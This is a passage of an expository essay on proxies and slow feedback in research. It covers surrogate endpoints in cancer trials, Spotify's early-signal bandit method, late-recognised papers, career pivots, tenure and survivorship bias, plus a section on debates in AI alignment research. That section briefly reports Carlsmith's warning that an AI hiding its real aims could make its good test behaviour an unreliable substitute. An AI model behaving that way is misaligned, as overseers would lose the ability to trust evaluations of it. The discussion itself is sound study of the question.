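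Suppose that grants depend on the milestone. People on unsound lines will test more molecules and report the best match. If 70% of them reach the milestone, reaching it should raise her belief only from 30% to 33%. Economists call this Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Similarly, in Louis and Dubova's simulations, the habits that made scientists' theories look most successful left those theories further from the truth than average.

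### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medicine has the most experience with proxies. An endpoint is the outcome a clinical trial measures, and a surrogate endpoint is an earlier measure used in its place. If the endpoint is survival, a trial has to run until enough patients have died to show a difference between treatments. A surrogate such as blood pressure can give an answer much sooner.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the standard definition of a surrogate endpoint in 1989. *Informed decision‐making* quotes his requirement that a surrogate "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint". His main criterion is that the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on that endpoint. Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate reading, learning whether the patient was treated should not change the doctor's estimate of the patient's risk.

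A measure can predict the outcome well and still fail this test. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients have a high level of some blood marker and 500 have a low level. Within ten years, 40% of the high group and 10% of the low group will die. A new drug moves 250 patients from high to low.

| | Deaths, high marker | Deaths, low marker | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 200 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 250 |
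| Drug, if the marker causes the deaths | 100 of 250 | 75 of 750 | 175 |
| Drug, if the marker is only a sign of the disease | 100 of 250 | 150 of 750 | 250 |

A trial that measured only the marker would give the same result in the last two rows. In the last row, 20% of treated patients with a low marker die, compared with 10% of untreated ones, so the marker fails Prentice's test. A drug could also lower a marker that does cause deaths and still kill patients in another way, such as by damaging the liver.

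Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) give a real example of this doubt in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*. Men with more extensive prostate cancer tend to have more of a protein called PSA in their blood, but the protein doesn't make the cancer progress. Lowering it might therefore do nothing for survival.

*Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* describes Prentice's definition as sound but impractical, because trials rarely meet its strict conditions. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* adds that a single trial usually has too little statistical power to check whether a surrogate captures a treatment's full effect on the final outcome. Statisticians therefore pool many trials and check whether the treatments that changed the surrogate most also lengthened life most. According to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints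 in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, another approach requires that a treatment can affect the final outcome only if it affects the surrogate. All of these checks need some trials that ran until the final outcome was known.

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, if the company then runs a trial to confirm that benefit. If the drug fails that trial, or the company never runs it, the FDA can quickly withdraw the approval.

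### How slow trials change what companies study

Proxies also affect which research people choose to do. Budish and colleagues studied this in cancer, where a patient's expected survival is a good guide to how long a trial will take. They compared two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A private company paid for a 3-year trial of a drug for cancer that had spread through the body. The government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had not spread.

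Companies may avoid slow trials for two reasons. They may be too impatient, valuing future profits less than society should. They may also run out of patent protection, since a US patent lasts 20 years and drug companies usually file for it before trials begin. Suppose society values each year's use of a drug 5% less than the previous year's, partly because a better drug may replace it. According to the formula in Budish and colleagues' model, the patent then covers 58% of the drug's total value if the trials take 3 years, 10% if they take 18, and none if they take 20 or more.

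To see whether companies behave this way, Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patient survival records. They divided patients into 201 groups by type of cancer and how far it had spread. There were nearly 12,000 trials for patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, about 10% of whom survived five years. There were about 6,000 for patients whose cancer had not spread, about 70% of whom survived five years. Only about 500 trials tried to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, a 10-percentage-point higher five-year survival rate was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. The pattern remained after adjusting for the number of patients or for the years of life lost.

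This could simply mean that early cancers are harder to study or that patients are less interested in new treatments for them. To test these explanations, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, cancers of the blood and lymphatic system. For these cancers, the FDA accepts surrogates based on blood cell counts and bone marrow. In their sample, 92% of the drugs approved for these cancers relied on a surrogate, compared with 53% for other cancers.

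At the same survival rate, blood cancers had about twice as many trials as other cancers, and their trial numbers didn't fall as survival improved. For cancers that kill quickly, where a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials, which makes it less likely that blood cancers are simply easier to study. Budish and colleagues estimate that shortening the wait for a drug by one year raises research investment by 7% to 23%.

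Running fewer slow trials would not be a mistake if society preferred quick results as strongly as companies do. Budish and colleagues therefore compared private trials with public ones. When survival rates were 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6% fewer public trials and about 13% fewer private ones. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted over 20 years and had a known sponsor, essentially all were public. The FDA had approved six drugs to prevent cancer, all of which relied on either surrogates or public trials. Companies tested cervical cancer vaccines, for instance, by whether they prevented infection with the virus that causes the cancer.

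Budish and colleagues then estimated how much life patients had lost because trials were slow. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for others, and the gap was widest where the wait for a survival result was longest. If other cancers had improved as much as blood cancers, five-year survival would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, adding 1.07 years of life per patient. For all Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003, that totals about 890,000 years of life.

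That number is very uncertain. Budish and colleagues' 95% confidence interval runs from about 70,000 to 1.7 million years of life, at their value of $100,000 per year. The estimate is based on a small number of blood cancers and assumes that other cancers could have improved as much with a good surrogate. It also covers all the losses from slow trials, including those from waiting that no policy could have avoided, and not just the losses from companies' bias.

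The comparison between public and private trials has weaknesses too. About half the trials in the registry have no recorded sponsor. Governments may also fund slow trials because companies don't, in which case public choices don't reliably show what society would choose if companies were not biased. The data also cannot show whether patents or impatience matters more. The case for the surrogates themselves is better because survival from blood cancers improved, but doctors already regarded these surrogates as sound. An unsound surrogate could have attracted just as many trials without helping patients.

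### Who pays to find a good proxy

Long-running public studies can help identify good surrogates, as they did for heart disease. According to Budish and colleagues, companies won approval for almost all of the main heart drugs, including statins and beta-blockers, by showing that they lowered blood pressure or LDL cholesterol. The Framingham Heart Study, a publicly funded project that followed people for decades, had identified both as risk factors, and later trials helped confirm them as surrogates.

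No company had much reason to pay for Framingham, because its competitors would have benefited just as much. Somebody had to wait decades for the study's final results before others could rely on a proxy instead. Researchers in a field who want a proxy for the results of slow work may also have to track many lines of research, including those that look unpromising early on, until they know how each turned out.

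### Combining early signals with late results

Someone with a partly reliable proxy can use it while waiting for the final result. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this, developed for the music and podcast service Spotify. The company wants to recommend new podcasts that people will still be playing two months later. If it relied only on the final result, it would learn nothing for 60 days, however many people it recommended a show to. Counting only early plays would be faster, but might favour shows that people try once and drop.

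The method uses old podcasts with complete 60-day records to measure how closely listening in the first few days is related to later listening. For a new podcast, each day of listening then updates the estimate for every later day.

The update is simple if there is only one early measure. The new estimate of a show's long-term score is

usual long-term score + w × (early score − usual early score),

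where the weight w is

c / (s² + v/n).

Here c is the covariance between shows' early and long-term scores, s² is the variance of early scores across shows, v is the variance between listeners to the same show, and n is the number of listeners so far.

Suppose the long-term scores of old shows average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Their early scores average 20, with a standard deviation of 5, and the correlation between the two is 0.6. Then c is 0.6 × 10 × 5 = 30. If v is 2,500 and a new show's first 100 listeners give it an early score of 25, the weight is 30/(25 + 25) = 0.6. The estimate of its long-term score rises from 50 to 53, and the estimate's standard deviation falls from 10 to 9.1.

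With millions of listeners, the weight would rise to 1.2 and the estimate to 56, but the standard deviation would fall only to 8. More early data can't reduce it further, because two shows with the same early score can have different long-term scores. In general, a perfectly measured early signal that has correlation ρ with the long-term result reduces the standard deviation to √(1 − ρ²) times its original value. Halving it requires a correlation of about 0.87.

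The method draws a random plausible score for each show from its current estimate and recommends the show with the highest draw. It still sometimes recommends little-known shows because their estimates are more uncertain. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret that improves as the early signals become more informative. If the signals are useless, the bound is the standard one for delayed results.

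An earlier version, *Impatient Bandits* (2023), compared the combined method with two simpler ones. Waiting for complete results did badly, because every choice before they arrived was a guess. Using only the first two days of listening did about as well as the combined method during the first month, then fell behind. Spotify now uses the combined method, after a large live test showed a significant benefit.

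Spotify can do this because it has complete records for many old podcasts. A foundation that has funded ten finished research programmes might find a correlation of 0.6 between their five-year reviews and their final worth, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 0.9. With a hundred programmes, it would run from 0.46 to 0.71. Even a hundred would be a poor guide to a slow programme if most of them were quick.

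### Papers that nobody cites for decades

Citations are the most common proxy in science, and they sometimes fail badly. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on heredity in peas in 1866, and biologists largely overlooked them until 1900. *Do younger Sleeping Beauties prefer a technological prince?* describes how Eugene Garfield, a pioneer of citation indexing, asked in 1970 whether scientists would have ignored Mendel's work if a citation index had existed a century earlier. The information scientist Anthony van Raan later gave the name "Sleeping Beauty" to a paper that gets almost no attention for years and then suddenly gets a lot.

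Papers that are recognized late are rare. *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets* reviews attempts to count them. Wolfgang Glänzel and colleagues searched papers from 1980 for those with only one or two citations in their first years and at least 100 later, and found fewer than 100. Using a slightly different definition, Glänzel and Garfield put the rate at 1.3 per 10,000 papers. According to *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, the probability that a paper with almost no citations will ever be noticed falls steeply over time.

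A researcher whose finished work has gone uncited for twenty years should not expect the field to discover it. If 100 in every 10,000 papers eventually became highly cited, and 1.3 of those 100 were slow starters, a committee that rejected all slow starters would miss only about 1% of the highly cited papers.

The count identifies neglected work by its later citations, so it leaves out sound papers that nobody ever noticed. It also covers all kinds of papers, and slow, unusual lines of research may produce more than their share of late successes. *Delayed Recognition* lists some proposed causes of neglect, including poor communication, authors' low standing and conflict with existing theory. Poor communication could delay recognition in any line of research, but the boldest lines are most likely to conflict with existing theory, so citations may be biased against them.

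Citations are even less useful before a slow line of research has its breakthrough, because there is little to cite yet. If 85% of sound slow lines and 90% of unsound ones draw few citations in their first ten years, a lack of citations should lower the student's belief that her line is sound only from 30% to 29%. A committee that treats it as strong evidence against her is comparing her with researchers whose results come quickly.

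### Should alignment researchers trust quick feedback?

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, openly disagree about how much to rely on a proxy. Much of their work is experiments on current models, which can give results within days or months. The most important question is whether the methods will still work on systems far more capable than people. Nobody has seen that result yet, and if the methods fail, researchers may find out too late to fix the problem.

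A smaller group works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for something to have beliefs and goals. They hope to find principles that would apply to any powerful AI, however people build it. They may work for years without a test that shows whether they are on the right track.

The theorist John Wentworth thinks that quick feedback pulls researchers towards easy problems. He compares them to a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see there. In his view, the hardest problems will matter most when AI is much more capable, and current models don't clearly show them. Researchers need publications and jobs, so they choose problems on which they can show progress. A field can then drift away from the hard problems even if each experiment is well done.

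Some theorists add that feedback helps most when people already know what they are aiming for. Charles Darwin set out on the *Beagle* believing that species did not change, so no one could have measured his progress toward the idea of evolution. Researchers this early in their work may need to stay confused for years. If they have to show progress, they may settle on whatever they can measure before they know whether it matters.

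Critics of agent foundations reply that people are bad at long chains of reasoning without evidence. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of being right, and nothing corrects a mistake, the chance that all 20 are right is 36%. Mathematical proof can make the steps inside a theory certain, but it can't show that the theory describes real AI systems. Many elegant models fit nothing in the world, and people mostly remember the few that did. Critics also ask why a theory that explains nothing about current AI models or people should be trusted to describe a future AI.

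The theorists point out that Alan Turing's model of computation and Albert Einstein's work on time both came largely from thinking, and that most experiments lead nowhere too. Their critics answer that Einstein's theory was accepted because it survived tests, and that a failed experiment at least rules out a wrong idea. The theorists can reply that they do use evidence about minds and machines, and that their problem is understanding the facts they already have.

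Experimenters and theorists both rely on a proxy for the final result: experimenters use how well a method works on current models, and theorists use how convincing an argument seems. Suppose experimenters can test 100 methods and keep the best, while theorists can think carefully about only five. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 will average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five about 1.16. Multiplying each figure by the proxy's correlation with the final result gives the expected gain over an average choice. If tests on current models have a correlation of 0.3, the experimenters gain 0.75 standard deviations, and the theorists do better only if their arguments have a correlation above 0.65. If the correlation for tests is 0.1, the theorists need only 0.22. The dispute is largely about these two correlations, which nobody has measured.

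### Which alignment research people can check

In a 2025 essay on using AI to do alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work by how people evaluate it. In some fields, people can measure success with a number, such as how well a model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, people argue over what an experiment means, but they can settle much of the argument with further experiments or mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they often continue to disagree.

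Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science, and he is optimistic about evaluating it. He is more worried about evaluating conceptual work, such as overall safety strategies and theories of agency. He expects people to need some conceptual work before they can safely build AI much more capable than humans. But he is cautiously optimistic that they can first build AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, without needing any major conceptual advance that is impossible to test.

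He also suggests evaluating work that nobody can check directly by examining how people or AI systems produced it. A method of judging arguments that works on questions with known answers may also work on questions without them. Experiments could test, for example, whether people judge difficult claims better after hearing two AI systems debate them. Carlsmith warns that an AI that hides its real aims could distort this evidence. Its good behaviour in tests would then be an unreliable substitute, like the blood marker that is only a sign of disease.

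Ideas can also move from theoretical to experimental research. Carlsmith notes that some early worries about deceptive AI were purely theoretical until models became capable enough for experiments. Until then, the lack of tests was little evidence for or against these ideas. This supports the theorists' case, but it also gives them a reason to say in advance what would make their ideas testable.

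### What the 2026 retrospectives add

Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, gives evidence for Wentworth's worry in *What just happened?* (2026). One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kind of answers that people preferred in comparisons. Several of the researchers behind it justified it as a step towards aligning more powerful AI. Ngo thinks the work soon became hard to tell apart from what someone who only wanted more capable models would have done, and that it helped lead to ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early thinking, has argued that the technique mattered little for ChatGPT. Ngo is unconvinced, partly because OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model with over 100 times as many parameters.

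In this example, people drifted towards making AI more capable, not just towards easier alignment problems. Ngo traces this partly to missing results. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a given project, so people can easily find a scenario in which their own work was useful. Theorists face the same temptation, because they can always imagine that their theory will be needed later. Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he objects that people ended up producing the opposite of what they said they wanted.

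But Ngo thinks some of Christiano's predictions have held up well. Christiano expected AI to improve more gradually than the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky did, and thought people might build very capable AI without any fundamentally new insight into intelligence. Ngo now favours using agent foundations to align systems built with today's methods, an approach he thinks Christiano's framework wrongly ruled out.

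Two other assessments give the experimental side some support. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also done better on several measures of alignment, such as following their developers' written specifications, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) argues that some earlier concerns don't apply to language models, but guesses that the work is only 10% to 20% done. A theorist can accept this and still doubt that the measures predict the behavior of far more capable systems.

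To narrow the disagreement, researchers could record which alignment methods look best on one generation of models and check whether they are still best on the next, much as statisticians pool trials to check a surrogate endpoint. If the rankings held across several large jumps in capability, that would strengthen the case for the experimenters' proxy. If methods that had looked good repeatedly failed after such a jump, that would strengthen the case for Wentworth's side. He and other theorists could also list the problems they consider hardest and check in five years how far experimental work had dealt with them.

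The theorists could support their approach by using their theories to predict something surprising about current models before anyone ran the experiment. If several such predictions came true, their judgement of arguments would deserve more trust. If the theories produced no such predictions after many years, that would count against them only to the extent that a good theory should have produced some by then. The comparison between generations is also limited, because the final jump may be to systems that differ from all earlier ones in the ways that matter most.

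## What research careers show about exploring and changing course

Nobody has yet compared judgements about alignment research with its final results, but economists and sociologists have studied how researchers' choices turned out in many other fields. They use databases that link millions of papers to their authors to track what happened after scientists changed subject, tried something new or won a secure job. Most of these studies judge the work by its citations. Scientists also choose their own paths, so differences in their results may partly reflect differences between them that existed before the choice.

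### The price of moving to a new subject

A pivot is a researcher's move away from their earlier subject. The largest study of pivots is *The pivot penalty in research*, published by Hill and colleagues in *Nature* in 2025. It covers 25.8 million papers. According to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?*, these appeared between 1970 and 2015 in 154 fields, and the study also covers 1.7 million US patents.

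Hill and colleagues measure a pivot by comparing the share of a paper's references that go to each journal with the shares in its author's earlier work. The score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of shares. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the paper cites none of the journals the author cited before. Suppose 80% of a biologist's references so far are to a cell biology journal and 20% are to a genetics journal. A paper with those shares reversed scores 0.53, and a paper that cites only chemistry journals scores 1.

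Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest pivots. Part of this gap comes from differences between researchers, since those who rarely change direction may also be better funded or better known. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher, the gap was smaller but remained. Patents followed the same pattern.

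The COVID-19 pandemic also helps test whether changing subject itself lowers a paper's impact. Researchers often leave a subject because their work there is going badly, and their next papers might then have done badly in any subject. In 2020, the pandemic gave scientists in many fields the same reason to move at the same time. Papers on the disease did unusually well, but among them, too, larger pivots went with lower impact. Scientists still chose whether to respond, so those who moved may still have differed from those who stayed.

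Even if the penalty for changing subjects were measured perfectly, it would not be enough to decide whether a researcher should stay. She needs to compare the new subject with what she would produce next in the old one, and her past record can be a poor guide to that. If her old subject is nearly exhausted and her next paper there has a 1% chance of being a hit, a 2.2% chance in a new subject is better.

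The penalty also applies to each paper separately. If she keeps working in the new subject, her later papers there will resemble her recent work and no longer count as large pivots. The study is therefore better evidence about the penalty for entering a subject than about how she would fare over decades in it.

Before the *Nature* version appeared, Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, reported one evaluator's concerns about the working paper. The evaluator thought it had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, and suggested the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer as other possible explanations. For example, a newcomer's paper might take longer to find readers, or editors might have become less willing to publish outsiders. The evaluator also questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields. Scientists working on quite different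 problems can cite the same general journals, and a scientist who never changes subject may start citing a new journal.

Late recognition is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If large pivots produced hits as often as small ones, about 70% of their hits would have to be recognized too late to be counted, assuming no hits from small pivots were missed. Papers that go unnoticed for decades are far rarer than that, though a delay of a few years could explain part of the gap.

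Hit rates also don't measure how big a hit is. A paper that founds a new field counts the same as one that just makes the top 5%. If only hits had value, hits from the largest pivots would need to be worth about 3.4 times as much on average as hits from the smallest for the two to be equally valuable. That is possible with heavy-tailed returns.

### When the whole field moves

Staying put can also hurt a researcher's career if everyone else leaves. In December 2012 a neural network called AlexNet set a new standard for recognising images. Over the next decade deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, displaced much of the statistical work that machine learning researchers had built their careers on. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) followed 5,359 scientists who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, the field's two main conferences, in the decade before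 2013, and tracked their papers there until 2022.

Bao and colleagues measured persistence by using a language model to score how closely the text of a scientist's papers in a given year resembled that of their earlier papers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was about 41. They measured impact by a paper's citation rank among all papers at the same conference in the same year.

Before 2013, persistence had no clear link with impact. After 2013, a persistence score 10 points higher went with a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower. The gap was close to zero until 2015 and then grew. More persistent scientists also published more, by about 0.28 papers a year for every 10 points. The chance of reaching the top 10% or top 5% was highest at low persistence, which gave scientists who wanted one outstanding paper a reason to move. Those who wanted the largest total, with each paper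 weighted by its citation rank, had a reason to stay.

Scientists with more to lose, because they had published many papers or worked in large, long-standing teams, changed their research more slowly. Bao and colleagues point out that this may be rational, because persistence kept the scientists' output high.

This finding doesn't necessarily contradict the pivot penalty, because the two studies measure different moves. A scientist who began using deep learning on a problem she had long studied would count as having moved in the deep-learning study. If she still cited much the same conferences and journals, the pivot study would score her move as small. The scientists in the deep-learning study were also moving in the same direction as their field, and the data include them only in years when they still published at its main conferences, so someone who left for biology is missing.

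Bao and colleagues tested whether persistent scientists lost citations only because their topics had gone out of fashion. Comparing papers on the same topic in the same year removed about a fifth of the penalty. They also matched 926 pairs of scientists who had similar records before 2013 but differed in how persistent they were afterwards. The more persistent scientists published about 0.84 more papers a year. Their citation rank was about one point lower, but that difference could be due to chance. The main statistical model explains only about 3% of the variation in impact, so impact depends mostly on other factors.

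Other studies that Bao and colleagues review suggest that the effect of changing topics depends on career stage. Frequent changes were associated with fewer papers early in a career and more papers later. A slight shift in focus could help postdoctoral researchers looking for a faculty job.

### What exploring was worth in four laboratories

Citation studies can't show which options a researcher considered and turned down. Structural biology is a rare exception. Between 2000 and 2015 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent $1.3 billion on the Protein Structure Initiative, whose laboratories worked out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The NIH required them to record every experimental trial, including the failures. Zhuo (2025), in *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff*, used these records to study how the four largest laboratories chose among projects, each of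 which was one protein. Ninety-eight percent of trials failed.

*Exploit or Explore?*, Zhuo's earlier version of the study, describes a laboratory choosing between two proteins on 30 May 2009. The first was a human protein linked to disease. Eight trials on it had failed, but a statistical model trained on past trials still gave the next one a 6.9% chance of success. The second came from a bacterium and was unlike anything the laboratories had tried, and its predicted chance was 0.1%. The laboratory chose the second, and the trial succeeded. The resulting structure had more downloads in its first six months than 79% of comparable ones.

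Zhuo compared the laboratories' choices with several rules for bandit problems. The rule that fitted best gives each possible trial the score

expected reward + √(e^λ₁/n) − λ₂t,

where n is 1 for the first trial on a protein, 2 for the second and so on, and t grows as the project gets older. The square root is a bonus for exploring, which shrinks as the laboratory learns more. For trials that the laboratories did run, the rule predicted a probability of 70% to 91% on average. For those they did not run, it predicted less than 1%. The Gittins index fitted much less well. The laboratories may never have calculated any such score, but they behaved roughly as if they had.

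At the Joint Center for Structural Genomics between 2005 and 2008, the bonus was 24.7 for a first trial and 8.2 for a ninth, on a scale where an ordinary structure was worth about 1,000. The bonus for a first trial was therefore worth as much as raising its chance of success by 2.5 percentage points, a large amount when the average trial succeeded only 2% of the time.

Zhuo estimated the value of exploration by simulating each laboratory's choices under different rules. Zhuo (2022), *Exploit or Explore?*, estimated that without exploration the laboratories would have produced 51% fewer structures and earned 57% fewer citations overall. The 2025 version instead reports a reward for each laboratory, based on what that laboratory seems to have valued. The table compares three alternative rules with the rule that best fitted each laboratory's own choices.

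| Laboratory | Always pick the trial that looks best | Try every new protein once, then pick the best | Know every protein's true odds and pick the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Center | +25% | +28% | +78% |
| Midwest Center | −71% | −43% | +91% |
| Northeast Consortium | −65% | −46% | +128% |

Two of the laboratories in the table would have lost about two thirds of their reward by not exploring, and the third would have gained a quarter. Even at the third, trying every new protein once did slightly better than never exploring. At the fourth laboratory, in New York, always picking the best-looking trial would have earned a slightly negative reward, though Zhuo warns that its data are unreliable. "About half" is therefore a poor summary of the latest results, and Zhuo can't explain why the laboratories differ so much.

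These are simulations, and their conclusions can change with the model of how likely each trial was to succeed. The earlier version estimated that without the programme's five-year pilot phase, the laboratories would have produced 23% fewer structures. In the 2025 version, a shorter pilot would have helped the Joint Center and made no clear difference to the others.

The laboratories also learned under unusually good conditions. Each ran an average of 35 trials a day, nearly as many as a researcher who runs one a year would complete in a forty-year career. They also learned something about similar proteins from each failed trial. The study supports exploration when results are frequent and clear, which is the case the bandit theory already covered.

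### Exploring over a whole career

Individual scientists explore too, over years instead of days. Many have a hot streak, a period when they produce several of their most successful works close together. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied what people worked on just before one. They used software to group paintings by style, films by type and scientific papers by topic. People tended to try a variety of styles or topics before a hot streak and concentrated on a few once it began.

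People who explored without then focusing, or focused without exploring first, were no more likely than usual to begin a hot streak. A good bandit rule likewise calls for exploring first and then focusing.

But the order of events doesn't show that focusing caused the success. A scientist whose first paper on a topic does well has an obvious reason to write more on it, so the early success may have caused the focus. Someone exploring quick topics can wait for a success before deciding where to settle, but on the student's slow line that signal might not come for thirty years, and she would have to choose her focus without it.

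In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) studied exploration across entire careers, using 49 million publications by 3 million scientists. Counting the fields in which someone has published would favour people with long careers, so they measured how fast that count grows as a scientist publishes more papers. The number of fields, F, grows roughly as N^β, where N is the number of papers. For Herbert Simon, who worked on economics, psychology and computer science, β was 0.72, so each doubling of his papers multiplied his number of fields by about 1.65. For a physicist who stayed within a narrow area, β was 0.23 and the multiple was 1.17.

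Lin and colleagues call the quarter of scientists with the highest β "generalists" and the quarter with the lowest "specialists". They count a paper as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the earlier work behind it. Generalists were more likely than specialists to write papers in the most disruptive 5% at every stage of their careers. Late-career generalists were about as likely to do so as specialists just starting out. Generalists also published fewer papers each year than specialists.

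Disruptive work became rarer in all groups, including generalists, as careers went on. The Asia Business Daily's *Why Do Older Scientists Become More Conservative?* reports a similar finding from a study of more than 12.5 million scientists. As the scientists gained experience, they became better at combining existing knowledge but less likely to overturn it.

This doesn't conflict with the pivot penalty either, because a paper can be disruptive without being among the most cited. Moving between fields could lower the chance of a hit and raise the chance of changing how people approach a question. Papers that cited more fields were less likely to be disruptive, so the results don't suggest that a paper should draw on as many fields as possible. Among papers that cited the same number of fields, those from teams with more generalists were still more likely to be disruptive, which Lin and colleagues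 take as a sign that generalists keep renewing the ideas they work from.

It is hard to say whether moving between fields caused the disruptive work, because Lin and colleagues calculate β from a whole career, including moves made after a success. Scientists who succeeded early may have won jobs that let them follow their curiosity, while others may have had to stay where they could publish.

### Secure jobs and patient funders

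If fear of failure keeps scientists on safe projects, as in Gross and Bergstrom's model, then job security should make them bolder. American universities provide that security through tenure, a permanent appointment that professors are either granted or refused after a probationary period. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 professors in 15 disciplines who won tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before tenure to five years after.

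About two thirds of the researchers began at least one new topic after tenure, and about a third dropped at least one. Almost all kept at least one old topic, so they were spreading their effort instead of starting again. Their papers also became more novel for science as a whole, meaning they cited combinations of earlier work that researchers rarely put together. But fewer of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their subfield and year, and their most cited paper tended to come before tenure.

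Hardly any of the researchers stopped publishing after tenure. Their publication rates rose until about the year before tenure, then stayed high in laboratory sciences such as biology and chemistry but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science.

About 5,000 of the professors published on a topic that was new to them after tenure. Their new topics produced hits more often than their continuing topics did over the same years, though both did so less often than the continuing topics had before tenure. This complements the pivot penalty by comparing moving with staying at the same point in a career. Tripodi and colleagues suggest that professors move on as their old subjects begin to yield less. The comparison leaves out anyone who tried a new topic and published nothing on it.

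Tenure is less strongly linked to risk-taking than to output. The trend in publication rates changed sharply at tenure, whether researchers received it six or fourteen years after their doctorate. It did not change this way among people with similar doctorates who worked in Europe or in US government laboratories. Novelty rose more gradually, with no obvious break at tenure, and Tripodi and colleagues say their analysis doesn't establish a cause.

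Part of the fall in hits after tenure may come from how universities decide whom to keep. Suppose every candidate writes ten papers before tenure, and each paper has a 5% chance of being a hit. About 40% of the candidates will have at least one hit. If universities kept only those people, the group's hit rate would be about 12.5% before tenure and would fall back to 5% afterwards, even if nobody changed how they worked. Universities don't choose so crudely, but any preference for people with early hits would have some of this effect.

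Funders can offer scientists limited security. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares two ways of funding biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, chooses scientists instead of projects, gives them freedom to change direction and tolerates early failure. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and require results agreed in advance, and a scientist whose project fails may not get another.

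HHMI chose scientists who were already outstanding, so Azoulay and colleagues compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. They gave more weight to those whose earlier records were most similar, and measured how each group changed over time. HHMI scientists published about 40% more papers than the comparison group would suggest, and nearly twice as many in the most cited 1%. They also moved into subjects that were new to them and had more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before. More hits and more flops are what one would expect if they were taking bigger risks.

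This is stronger evidence for patience than the tenure study, because it compares similar people under different rules. But it can't isolate the effect of patience, because HHMI scientists also received generous funding and the prestige of being chosen, and HHMI may have spotted promise that did not show in their publication records. HHMI also reviewed its scientists after about five years, which is too soon to judge work like the student's slow line.

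### The people and projects missing from the data

All of these studies can suffer from survivorship bias, the error of judging a strategy only by the people who lasted long enough to appear in the data. Suppose 100 generalists and 100 specialists begin careers, and 10 in each group make an important discovery. All the discoverers stay in science, as do 80% of the other specialists, because they publish steadily, but only 20% of the other generalists stay. Forty years later, 10 of the 28 remaining generalists have made a discovery, compared with 10 of the 82 remaining specialists. Someone who studied only the survivors would think generalists were about three times as successful, though 10% of each original group made a discovery.

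The study of generalists may be skewed in a similar way. Its main comparison covers 87,419 scientists whose careers lasted at least 40 years, about 3% of those with five or more papers. Generalists published less, so more of them may have failed to get or keep a job and been left out. The tenure study also leaves out people who were denied tenure, and anyone who published nothing in the five years on either side of the decision.

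Many of the scientists Bao and colleagues studied stopped publishing at the two conferences after 2012, and the number publishing there fell from 1,398 that year to 588 in 2015. Those who left had generally published less and had less impact than those who stayed, but had been equally persistent. To account for this, Bao and colleagues put them back into the data and assumed that each had carried on at their earlier level. The penalty for persistence became slightly larger. That assumption can't be checked, since nobody knows what the leavers would have produced.

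Data on research careers can miss failed projects as well as people. Hill and colleagues found that work involving larger pivots was less likely to be published, so a count of published papers may understate the risk of changing course. The protein laboratories and their smaller partners tried 335,553 proteins and published 10,501 different structures. A database of publications would contain those structures but almost nothing about the other 325,000 or so attempts.

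The record of the student's slow line would be even more misleading. Of a hundred students who follow the stopping rule, about 82 give up after 27 years without a breakthrough. Those who had published almost nothing would be missing from the studies of tenure and of generalists. If they then changed subject, their next paper might not count as a pivot, because there would be few or no earlier references to compare it with. The 18 who succeeded would be easy to find, and a study of their careers alone would make decades of persistence look like a reliable route to discovery.

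## Planning one career around a slow bet

Nobody can tell at the start of their careers which 18 students in a hundred will succeed on the slow line and which 82 will give up. Without knowing which group she is in, a student has to decide how long to look around before she commits, and arrange her working life so that she could cope with being one of the 82.

### How long to explore before committing

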